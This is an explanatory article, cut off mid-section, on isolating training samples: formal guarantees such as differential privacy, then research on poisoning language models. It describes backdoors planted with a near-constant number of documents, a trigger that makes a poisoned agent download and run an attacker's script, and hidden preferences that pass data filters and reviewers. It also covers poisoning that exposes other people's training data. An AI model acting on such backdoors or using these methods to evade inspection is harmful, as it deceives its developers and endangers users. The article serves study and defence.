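# Isolation between training samples in machine learning

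## What it means to isolate training samples

A machine-learning system isolates training samples when it meets two conditions. One person's contribution to the training data cannot change the results other people get from the model, or can change them only within a known limit, and other people cannot use the model to find out what that person contributed. A training sample is one unit of training data as the training program counts it: an image, a fixed-length text sequence, a pair of answers ranked by preference, or an episode of reinforcement learning.

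Ordinary training offers no such isolation. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that wants a code-completion model for its own engineers. If the company trains on all its repositories, the model may show engineers code they have no permission to read. If it trains only on the repositories open to everyone, the completions get worse. *Learned-Database Systems Security* (2022) traces the difficulty to learning itself, which adds a flow of information from training data to output. For example, Python's runtime applies the same memory-management rules to every program, whereas a memory manager that learns from a program's past behaviour makes decisions that depend on that behaviour.

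### How training spreads a sample's effect

A neural network computes its output from an input and from a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is the search for good values of those numbers, and nearly all of it uses some form of gradient descent. The program draws a random batch of samples; *The Secret Sharer* (2018), a study of unintended memorisation, gives 32 to 1,024 as a common batch size. For each sample the program computes a loss, which measures how far the model's output lies from the desired one, and a gradient, which records how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then averages the gradients into what University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* terms the batch gradient, and moves the parameters a small step against it:

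w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here w stands for the parameters, g₁ to g_B for the gradients of the B samples in the batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The program repeats this with new batches and usually passes over the whole training set several times, so each sample contributes more than once.

After the averaged update, there is one new value of w and no record of how much each sample moved it. The program computes the next batch's gradients at this new w, so an early sample also affects what later samples contribute. The finished model computes every output from the final w, so every output depends on all the samples used in training.

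A one-parameter model, ŷ = w·x, illustrates the effect. Its ten training samples have x = 1, 2, …, 10 and y = 2x. The loss for one sample is ½(wx − y)², and its gradient is x(wx − y). Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01 and all ten samples in each batch. The average gradient is −77, so the first step moves w to 0.77. After eleven steps, w is within 0.01 of 2, where the average gradient is zero (the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x² is 770/385 = 2). The model then predicts about 6 at x = 3.

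If only the tenth sample changes, from (10, 20) to (10, 0), the first step reaches 0.57 instead of 0.77, and training settles at 570/385, about 1.48. The prediction at x = 3 falls 26%, from 6 to 4.44, even though the sample at x = 3 is unchanged. The same change of 20 units in the first sample, from (1, 2) to (1, −18), lowers the prediction by a tenth as much, to 5.84.

The influence of a sample is the difference between the model trained with it and the model trained without it. Influence varies a great deal and depends on the other data. Deleting the original (10, 20) leaves the fitted w at exactly 2, because the remaining nine samples lie on the same line, but deleting the altered (10, 0) moves w from 1.48 back to 2. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how defences for machine learning interact with other risks, illustrates the same variation in classifiers, where removing a sample far from the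 boundary between two classes changes nothing, while samples close to the boundary have high influence.

Low measured influence does not guarantee isolation. The owner of the tenth sample had no influence when submitting (10, 20) but a large influence when submitting (10, 0), under the same training procedure. A guarantee has to cover every value the sample could have taken.

### Integrity and confidentiality

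Isolation protects integrity if my sample cannot alter your results, and confidentiality if my access to the model cannot reveal your sample. The ten-point fit protects neither. Integrity fails because the person who supplied the tenth sample changed someone else's prediction. To see why confidentiality fails, suppose an observer knows the other nine samples, knows that the tenth lies at x = 10, and obtains the rounded prediction 4.44 at x = 3. Dividing by 3 gives w = 1.48, and multiplying by 385 gives 569.8 for the sum of x·y. The nine known samples account for 570, so the observer estimates the missing y as −0.2/10 = −0.02, very close to its true value of 0.

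Real models have vastly more parameters and their observers know much less, but attacks of this general kind exist. Researchers reconstructed a recognisable though inexact face, reproduced by Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), by repeatedly querying a facial-recognition service with access only to its predictions. Teaching slides from Carnegie Mellon University classify this kind of attack, called model inversion, as a violation of confidentiality. They classify targeted poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training samples to cause particular errors, as a violation of integrity, and untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's accuracy across the board, as an attack on availability. Both kinds of poisoning work by changing other people's results, so a limit on influence is relevant to both in the same way.

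### Three formal guarantees

The strictest guarantee, non-interference, comes from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, modelled a computer as a machine whose users issue commands; the commands change the machine's state, and each user receives outputs. Take any sequence of commands w and strike out every command that a group of users G issued, leaving a shorter sequence P_G(w). The group G does not interfere with a group G′ if, for every w and every user u in G′,

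output to u after w = output to u after P_G(w).

For example, if the commands that create, modify or delete a file do not interfere with a user, then nothing anyone does with those commands can change what that user reads from the file. If the file did not exist at the start, the user will always be told that it does not exist.

Tiwari and colleagues restate the property with two starting states in place of two command sequences, and then carry it over to training data. They divide a dataset D into security domains d₁, …, d_m, each a part of the data under one access rule. A user's access policy a is the set of domains that the user may draw on. Two datasets D and D′ agree under a if every domain in a has the same contents in both; the other domains may differ in any way at all. A model M satisfies non-interference with respect to a if, for every query x,

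D and D′ agree under a ⇒ M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x).

M_D is the model trained on D, and its output is the full probability distribution over possible answers. Protected data must not change any answer's probability, even slightly, or affect when the model stops generating. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent definition in terms of users. It implies a condition close to the original deletion test, that the output distribution would stay the same if the operator removed every item the user may not read. When several people will read an output, only data that all of them may read can influence it.

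Non-interference has limits. Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 paper sets aside the case in which someone uses logic or statistics to infer unauthorised information from information they are authorised to have. A non-interfering model may still disclose a secret from a protected document if an accessible document repeats it. Non-interference also implicitly assumes that the initial state contains no sensitive information, according to *Noninterference*, Purdue University's lecture slides on the 1982 paper. This matters for a company that fine-tunes an existing model, because the guarantee covers only the new training, and the starting parameters may already reflect protected text.

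Differential privacy permits influence and puts a bound on it. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ only in the data of one unit, for instance one user. A randomised training procedure f satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Ignoring δ, which is normally tiny, ε = 1 means that an outcome with a probability of 1% without a given person's data has a probability of at most 2.7% with it. At ε = 8 the bound is about 2,981 times the original probability, which exceeds 100% for the same outcome, so the inequality no longer limits how far its probability can rise. Wutschitz and colleagues note that in theory only values up to about 1 offer meaningful protection, that values as high as 10 have weakened concrete attacks in practice, and that safe values are still debated.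 The practical evidence covers only attacks that people have tried, while the inequality holds against any attack.

The definition compares probabilities, so training has to involve chance. The ten-point fit always returns w = 2 on one dataset and w = 1.48 on its neighbour, so it can't satisfy the definition for any finite ε unless δ is 1. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each sample's gradient and adds noise to the batch's combined gradient. If ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities must be equal. Wutschitz and colleagues treat non-interference as equivalent to this extreme case, provided that each user may read the data they contributed.

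A certified radius concerns one output of one trained model. Write f_D(x) for the answer to x after training on D. The number k is a certified radius for that answer if

f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every D′ that differs from D in at most k samples.

The least-squares fit above has a radius of 0 at x = 3, since the tenth sample alone changes the answer. A different fitting rule, which computes y/x for each sample and takes the median, has a radius of 4. All ten ratios equal 2, and the median of ten numbers is the average of the fifth and sixth in order. Altering four samples by any amount leaves both of those at 2, but altering five can change one of them. The radius of 4 applies only to this dataset. If the ratios had differed from one another, altering a single sample might have changed the median. Differential privacy, by contrast, must hold for every dataset.

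The guarantees also differ in what they protect. Differential privacy addresses both integrity and confidentiality, because the same inequality limits what an observer can infer about one unit and how far an attacker who controls one unit can raise the probability of a chosen outcome. A certified radius guarantees only integrity. It fixes one answer, but the model's other answers may still vary with a single sample and reveal that sample. Non-interference protects both properties completely against domains outside the user's policy and not at all against domains inside it. A policy written for confidentiality lists what a user may read, which can differ from what the user should trust. Non-interference therefore doesn't protect an engineer who may read a poisoned repository from its contents.

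### The comparison with memory safety

Programming languages offer a familiar model of isolation. In a memory-safe language such as Java, code can read and write only the memory that it can reach through its own variables. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) formally defines this idea as a form of non-interference. It gives the example of a procedure that decodes an image while the same program has a window object elsewhere in memory. In an unsafe language, the decoder could corrupt the window by writing past the end of the image buffer. A programmer using a memory-safe language can rule this out just by checking that the decoder cannot reach the window.

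For a small idealised language, they prove that if the same code runs twice with different contents in the unreachable memory, both runs go on for ever, both stop with an error, or both finish with the same result (up to the internal names of memory blocks) and leave the unreachable memory unchanged. This guarantees both integrity and secrecy. Some practical relaxations that they examine give up part of the secrecy but still stop code from modifying memory it cannot reach.

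If the memory analogy is applied to training, a sample would correspond to a region of memory, and another person's query to a piece of code with no pointer to that region. The published comparisons concern other parts of machine learning, so for training the analogy helps explain the idea but doesn't establish any result. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, apply the name of a classic memory error to a finished model that processes several users' requests in one batch, where one user's text can fill the limited capacity of part of the network and crowd out another's. They liken this to early time-sharing computers, which had to keep each user's data separate on shared hardware. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, build attacks that copy memory between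 users' positions in such a batch, and they take non-interference between users as the property to prove. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares memory corruption with prompt injection, in which text in a model's input overrides its instructions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) make a similar comparison with buffer overflows in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*.

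The analogy with software isolation also fails because a model needs its samples, whereas the image decoder needs nothing from the window and works just as well when isolated. All ten samples in the fit affect the same w, which every prediction uses, so preventing the tenth sample from affecting w means discarding it. If the ban covered every sample and every query, we could change any dataset into any other, one sample at a time, without changing w, so the model would learn nothing from its data. A checker would also have no illegal access to catch, since a poisoned sample's gradient enters the average in the same way as every other sample's.

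Developers can still limit a sample's influence or confine it to part of the model. Google PAIR describes differential privacy as a limit on how much a model can learn from any one data point. This limit reduces accuracy. In the University of Washington's test on handwritten letters, a network reached 90% accuracy without differential privacy, 82% at ε = 3.0 and 78% at ε = 1.5. Tiwari and colleagues point out that the limit applies to all users, including those with every right to the data. They instead confine each domain's influence to separate parameters, which the system switches off for users without access. The model can then learn as much as possible from a domain's data for the benefit of users who are allowed to read it.

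### The choice of unit

Each guarantee applies to a unit of data, and its usefulness depends on what that unit includes. The unit should include every copy of the secret if the goal is confidentiality, and everything that one attacker can supply if the goal is integrity.

Differential privacy weakens when a secret spans several units. If k units are changed one at a time, each change multiplies the permitted ratio of probabilities by e^ε, so the group of k has a weaker guarantee of kε, called group privacy (δ grows as well). Suppose a company trains on its email, and a confidential price occurs in forty messages, four in each of ten employees' mailboxes, all belonging to one project. The program cuts each message into two sequences, and the price appears in both. The table shows what a guarantee of ε = 1 means for the price under different units.

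| Privacy unit | Units that contain the price | ε for the price | Permitted ratio of probabilities, ignoring δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 80 | 80 | about 5.5 × 10³⁴ |
| Document (one message) | 40 | 40 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| User (one mailbox) | 10 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| Domain (the project) | 1 | 1 | about 2.7 |

A claim of ε = 1 would be accurate for all four systems, but only the last formally protects the price. It is also by far the hardest to achieve, because the procedure must hide the effect of a whole project's mail. The security domains that Tiwari and colleagues built from Reddit data hold between 3,000 and 900,000 samples each. A guarantee of ε = 8 per sample, which they call moderate, becomes ε = 24,000 for the smallest domain as a whole.

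Wutschitz and colleagues warn that counting by user means assuming that contributors are independent. People who work together quote and forward one another's text, often in groups that the data's operator does not know about. Removing duplicates helps, but because matching is imperfect, correlations between users remain.

The number of units also matters. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that training separate parameters for every domain could require too many resources if each of millions of users has their own domain, and they consider user-level differential privacy the more natural choice in that case. What a certified radius guarantees also depends on the unit. A radius of 50 sequences doesn't cover an attacker who contributes a single long document if the training program splits that document into 60 sequences.

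## How attackers use some samples to change or expose others

Much of the training text for large language models comes from web pages that anyone can write, so an attacker can contribute samples without breaking into a developer's systems. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (words or parts of words). That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public corpus for training language models.

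*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies samples and the victim trains on them in the usual way. In model poisoning, the attacker also tampers with the training procedure and passes on the finished model. Data poisoning tests isolation more directly, because the attacker's samples can affect the model only through the parameters that everyone's data share. Many such attacks plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

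### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker who poisons pretraining data controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, so attacks seemed to become less practical as models grew. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and increased the amount of clean data.

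The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the best ratio for a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise.

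They scored the attack by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and they took a rise of more than 50 as a sign of visible degradation. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor emerged at similar stages of training in all the models, although the larger ones had by then seen far more clean text.

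This may seem odd given the ten-point fit, where more clean samples would have pulled w back towards 2. The difference could lie in the trigger. Add a parameter v that matters only when a trigger is present:

ŷ = w·x + v·t, with t = 1 if the input contains the trigger and t = 0 otherwise.

The gradient of the loss with respect to v is t(wx + vt − y), which is zero for every clean sample because t = 0. Suppose the clean data keep w at 2, v starts at 0, the batch size is ten and the learning rate is 0.01. Each poisoned sample has x = 3, t = 1 and y = −100, and moves v 0.1% of the way from its current value to −106. After 250 poisoned samples in separate batches, v is about −23.5, whether the training set also holds ten thousand clean samples or ten million. Without the trigger, the prediction at x = 3 is still 6. Real networks have no parameter reserved for the trigger, so clean data can interfere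 with a backdoor, but the example shows how the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share.

Souly and colleagues checked the pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned samples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Further training on only clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples.

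The number of poisoned samples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they were followed by a trigger. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack's success. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, or with a similar-looking phrase in its place. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service produced the same pattern.

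The 250-document figure applies only to the gibberish backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training, or whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in that study was much smaller than frontier models. It concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

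### Survival through later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both open questions with a backdoor meant to make an agent take a harmful action, downloading and running a script from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that issues commands on a computer, first on example conversations and tasks, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

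The two triggers tested were a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, and any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur in a user's own request. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts, for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
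|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates count any success in 32 attempts, so they are higher than single-attempt rates would be. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure is justified because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The file paths in the test did not appear in the poisoned text, so the poisoned models had learned a general pattern. Models trained without poison never issued the command. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they matched the unpoisoned models on tests of general ability.

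Much smaller amounts of poison had a much weaker effect. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, the attack succeeded 20% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it succeeded 1.4% of the time, although 2,500 is ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiments. The harmful command therefore seems to need far more poison than gibberish does, but each of the lower rates was tested in only one training run. The experiment doesn't test whether a fixed number of documents works at every scale, because all three models trained on the same amount of data.

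Other kinds of poison fade more during fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that uses posts in public discussions to favour one entity over another. The effect on pretrained models was roughly stable across sizes, but later fine-tuning removed more of it from larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Harmful commands showed the opposite trend. The difference may arise because clean fine-tuning rarely changes behaviour tied to an unusual trigger, but does change ordinary answers, which a general preference affects. The two experiments also used different data and measures of success, so they can't show whether this explanation is right.

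Poison that lowers a model's general quality follows a different rule again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when a share ε of their training tokens was corrupt (this ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy). The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed

Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

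where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a smooth model near its best parameters, a would normally be 2. Corruption shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, and because the loss is flat at its minimum, the damage grows with the square of the shift. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. For this sort of damage, the share of poisoned data is the relevant quantity, so extra clean data does help.

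### Poison that passes inspection

Poisoned documents that break off into gibberish should be fairly easy for a developer to spot by reading them. The documents in the agent experiment would be harder to spot because they looked like ordinary technical writing. Souly and colleagues also describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a specific prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training data.

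Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, poses a more basic problem for inspection. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for instance, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then says "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. None of the lists mentions cats, so a reviewer checking one sample at a time finds nothing to object to. The teacher's preference changes which numbers it tends to choose, and the student learns that shift from thousands of lists.

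Nief and colleagues dispute how robust the effect is. They studied LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves an original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA.

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits its complexity. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the parameters were fine-tuned. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. A Qwen student trained at rank 32 on data from a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to the GPT models.

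Subliminal learning also largely failed when the teacher and student came from different model families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) overcame this limit by replacing the number lists with ordinary instructions and answers. The instructions came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 such as "Explain what an API is". The researchers told a teacher, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to love a target and to answer concisely. The four main targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. The researchers then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which another language model detected any positive feeling towards it. The remaining data looked like training data for short answers.

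They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on the results and asked each one 50 variants of "Name your favourite …". In nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, the student named the target more often, while students trained on clean data almost never named it. The exception was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the target, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not adopt the attitude.

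The paper counts eleven defences applied to the data, one of which is a control that discards 10% of samples at random. The others included:

- searches for unusual word frequencies;
- reviews by a language model, in one version with a full description of the attack and its target;
- rewriting every answer with a different model;
- four methods that look for outliers or clusters in numerical representations of the samples;
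- a classifier trained on actual poisoned samples.

The word searches and model reviews flagged less than 6% of the poisoned samples, about as many as they flagged in clean data. The same methods had worked on more conventional attacks. In one dataset with an inserted trigger word, the word search and the model review each caught every sample. The table shows how often two students named the target after three of the treatments, with Gemma-3 as the teacher.

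| Student | Target | 10% removed at random | Review by a fully informed model | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
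| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Rewriting seems to have had a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. It cut the rate for Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24%, and the rate for Stalin in GPT-4.1 from 33% to 8%. The classifier reduced the rate for Stalin to zero in GPT-4.1 Mini but left the rates for the other three targets between 34% and 56%. No defence worked consistently, even though several relied on knowledge that a real defender would lack.

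The researchers also made a backdoored version, in which hints of Reagan in a prompt triggered a preference for Catholicism. This version survived both the fully informed review and the rewriting. Auditing the trained model was more promising against the simple attack, which gave the model a plain pro-Reagan preference. Direct questions raised suspicion in every test of that model, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model, but they worked much less well on the backdoored version.

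An attacker needs considerable access to do this. In the main experiments, every sample came from the poisoned teacher, which resembles a malicious data supplier more than a single contributor among thousands. In smaller tests, success depended on the share of samples that were poisoned. Mixing 2,000 poisoned samples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 poisoned with 6,000 clean. This differs from what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, possibly because clean answers to similar questions counteract a preference that has no trigger. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern in the samples, and they studied only training for short answers.

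Better filters for single samples won't remove this problem, because influence also depends on the other data and on the model's starting parameters.

### What a model reveals about its data

Training also leaves traces of individual samples in a model. A model has memorised a sample to the extent that training on that sample changes how the model responds to it, for example by making the exact text more probable. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) considers three attacks that exploit such traces. Membership inference determines whether a particular sample was in the training set, which may reveal a person's diagnosis if the set came from a medical trial. Attribute inference works out an unknown fact about someone in the training set from facts the attacker already has. Extraction recovers a secret text, such as a credit card number, from a language model.

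For membership inference, the attacker needs to know what the model's loss on the sample would have been with and without training on it. A common approach is to train shadow models, which imitate the target model, half of them with the sample and half without. The attacker then checks which group's losses better match the target model's loss. Some samples are easy to predict whether or not a model has trained on them, so the two groups' losses overlap and many guesses are wrong. Tramèr and colleagues therefore report the percentage of training samples an attack identifies when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of other samples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a strong existing attack identified 7% of the training samples.

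For extraction, the attacker asks the model to score every possible value of the secret and ranks the values from most to least likely. The exposure of the secret, in bits, is

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value).

A six-digit number has a million possible values, so its exposure runs from 0 to about 20 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Raw rankings favour numbers like 123456, to which any language model assigns a high probability. To correct for this, attackers subtract the average score each number gets from shadow models that never saw the secret. In tests on small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, the correction raised the average exposure from 3.1 to 7.4 bits.

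### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

*Truth Serum* combined these privacy attacks with data poisoning. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker could expose training data by controlling the training code or by repeatedly sending malicious updates during joint training. Tramèr and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who adds some samples once, before training, and can afterwards only query the model.

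The attacker wants to increase the influence of someone else's sample. Adding many correct copies of it would be counterproductive, because the model would then learn the sample whether or not the original was in the training set. The attacker needs the other data to leave the outcome undecided so that the victim's sample determines it.

An attacker who can add samples to a nearest-neighbour classifier's training set can find out whether a particular photograph is already in it. The classifier labels an input by a majority vote among the k closest training samples. Suppose k = 3 and the target photograph's correct label is "ship". The attacker adds one copy labelled "ship", another labelled "truck", and a slightly altered version also labelled "truck". If the original is in the training set, the three closest samples are the three identical copies, and the classifier returns "ship" by two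 votes to one. If it is absent, the altered version becomes the third closest sample and the result is "truck". A single query with the target photograph therefore reveals membership with certainty, provided that no other training sample is as close to it as the altered version.

Neural networks don't have such clean ties, but mislabelled copies of a sample have a similar effect. They teach the model to expect the wrong label, which makes the correctly labelled original an outlier with a large influence. Without poisoning, models were at least 99.98% confident in the correct label for one picture of a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training set, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% for models that had trained on the original and at most 2.4% for the others, so any model above 2.4% had trained on the original.

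Adding eight mislabelled copies of each target, about 0.03% of the 25,000 training images, raised the share of members identified from 7% to 59%. For an attacker who wanted to find half of the members, it cut the share of non-members wrongly flagged from 24% to 0.05%. The researchers attacked 250 images at once in these models, so the total amount of poison was larger, but a test with 50 targets gave similar results. The attack had its greatest effect on the images that had been safest. Among the 5% hardest to identify, four mislabelled copies raised the success rate from 0.1% to 43%. People can't rely on having typical data for privacy, because an attacker can make their data stand out.

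Poisoning also improved attribute inference. On a dataset of demographic records, 16 poisoned samples per target raised the share of women the attack correctly identified as women from 1% to 30%, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing gender from the person's other attributes.

Extraction needed somewhat more poison. The researchers placed a random six-digit number after a 125-token passage in a training set of about 3 million tokens. They then added the same passage 64 times with a meaningless continuation, which made up 0.3% of the data, and exposure rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. When the attacker could also choose the passage before the secret, exposure rose to 11.4 bits, and the median number of guesses was 230, compared with 9,018 without poisoning. According to the abstract, poisoning less than 0.1% of the data improves attacks by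 one to two orders of magnitude, but this fits the image and demographic tests better than the language test. The 39-fold reduction in guesses also requires the attacker to control text next to the secret, which is a strong assumption.

An attacker who controls a large share of the training data can expose everyone else's. Tramèr and colleagues simulated two parties, such as hospitals, that train a model together on equal amounts of data. One party gave all its samples the same label, which made it easier to tell which samples the other party had used in training. When the attack was set to identify half of those samples, the share of unused samples it wrongly flagged as training data fell from 24% to 3%.

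Cryptography does not prevent these attacks. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. It guarantees that nobody learns more than the result itself reveals. This is useful when the result is small, as when two millionaires learn only which of them is richer, but a trained model may reveal a great deal. The protocol also doesn't stop an attacker from choosing harmful inputs, because doing so breaks none of its rules.

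Limiting each sample's influence addresses the cause more directly. The researchers tried a simple version, capping the loss that any one sample could contribute. A moderate cap made the targeted attack much less effective but had little effect on membership inference without poisoning and none on the attack by the party with half the data. A very tight cap reduced membership inference without poisoning almost to chance, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success rate. Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee because its bound on each sample's influence holds even when the dataset is poisoned.

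### Later attacks on language models

Later work moved the attack earlier, before the victim's data enter the system. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) describes pretrained models altered so that membership inference works better on any data later used to fine-tune them. Its tests covered image and language models and included invented patient records that linked a name to a rare disease. According to *Forget to Flourish* (2024), Feng and Tramèr modified a model's initial weights to trap fine-tuning data, but their attacker needed the fine-tuned weights to recover it. *Forget to Flourish* considers an attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model. These are model poisoning attacks, which concern a company that downloads a model from an untrusted source. Data poisoning can have a similar effect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which poisoned pretraining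 data increased the leakage of personal information from later fine-tuning.

Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, studied an attacker who contributes samples to the same training set as the victim. The attacker knows the format of the victim's record, such as a form with a Social Security number, but not the number itself. The poisoned samples make other values in the same field unlikely, so that the model can fit the true value only by memorising it. The attack recovered up to 86% of the secrets from language models when the attacker had access only to the data, and reached 100% when the attacker could also alter the training objective. The data-only attacker prepared the samples using a substitute model with the same architecture as the target model, which is easier to obtain if the target starts from a public model.

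Mamun and colleagues found that training with DP-SGD, a differentially private method, stopped the model from generating secrets from its training data. They also claim to have recovered secrets from models trained this way, at privacy settings that left the models useful, by comparing the loss on each candidate value with the loss on similar values. The mathematical guarantee still holds against this attack, since it covers every way of querying the model. If a random six-digit secret occurs in only one privacy unit, ε = 8 limits the chance of a correct first guess to about 0.3%, plus δ. But if the attacker can narrow the secret down to 100 equally likely values, the same ε allows a first guess that is almost always correct. The attack's success under DP-SGD therefore depends on ε, the number of candidates and the privacy unit.

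## Keeping samples apart inside a batch

Training programs process the samples of a batch together because GPUs, the processors that run most neural networks, work most efficiently on many inputs at once. In the ten-point fit, processing samples together does not change any sample's own gradient, and the program combines information from different samples only when it averages their gradients. Many real models mix samples earlier, while computing outputs or losses, so one sample can change another's gradient before the program updates any parameters. The same operations can mix different users' requests when a trained model answers several at once, and most of the research is about that case.

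### Operations that mix samples

Batch normalisation, which is common in image models, rescales each value inside the network using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that value over the batch:

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ.

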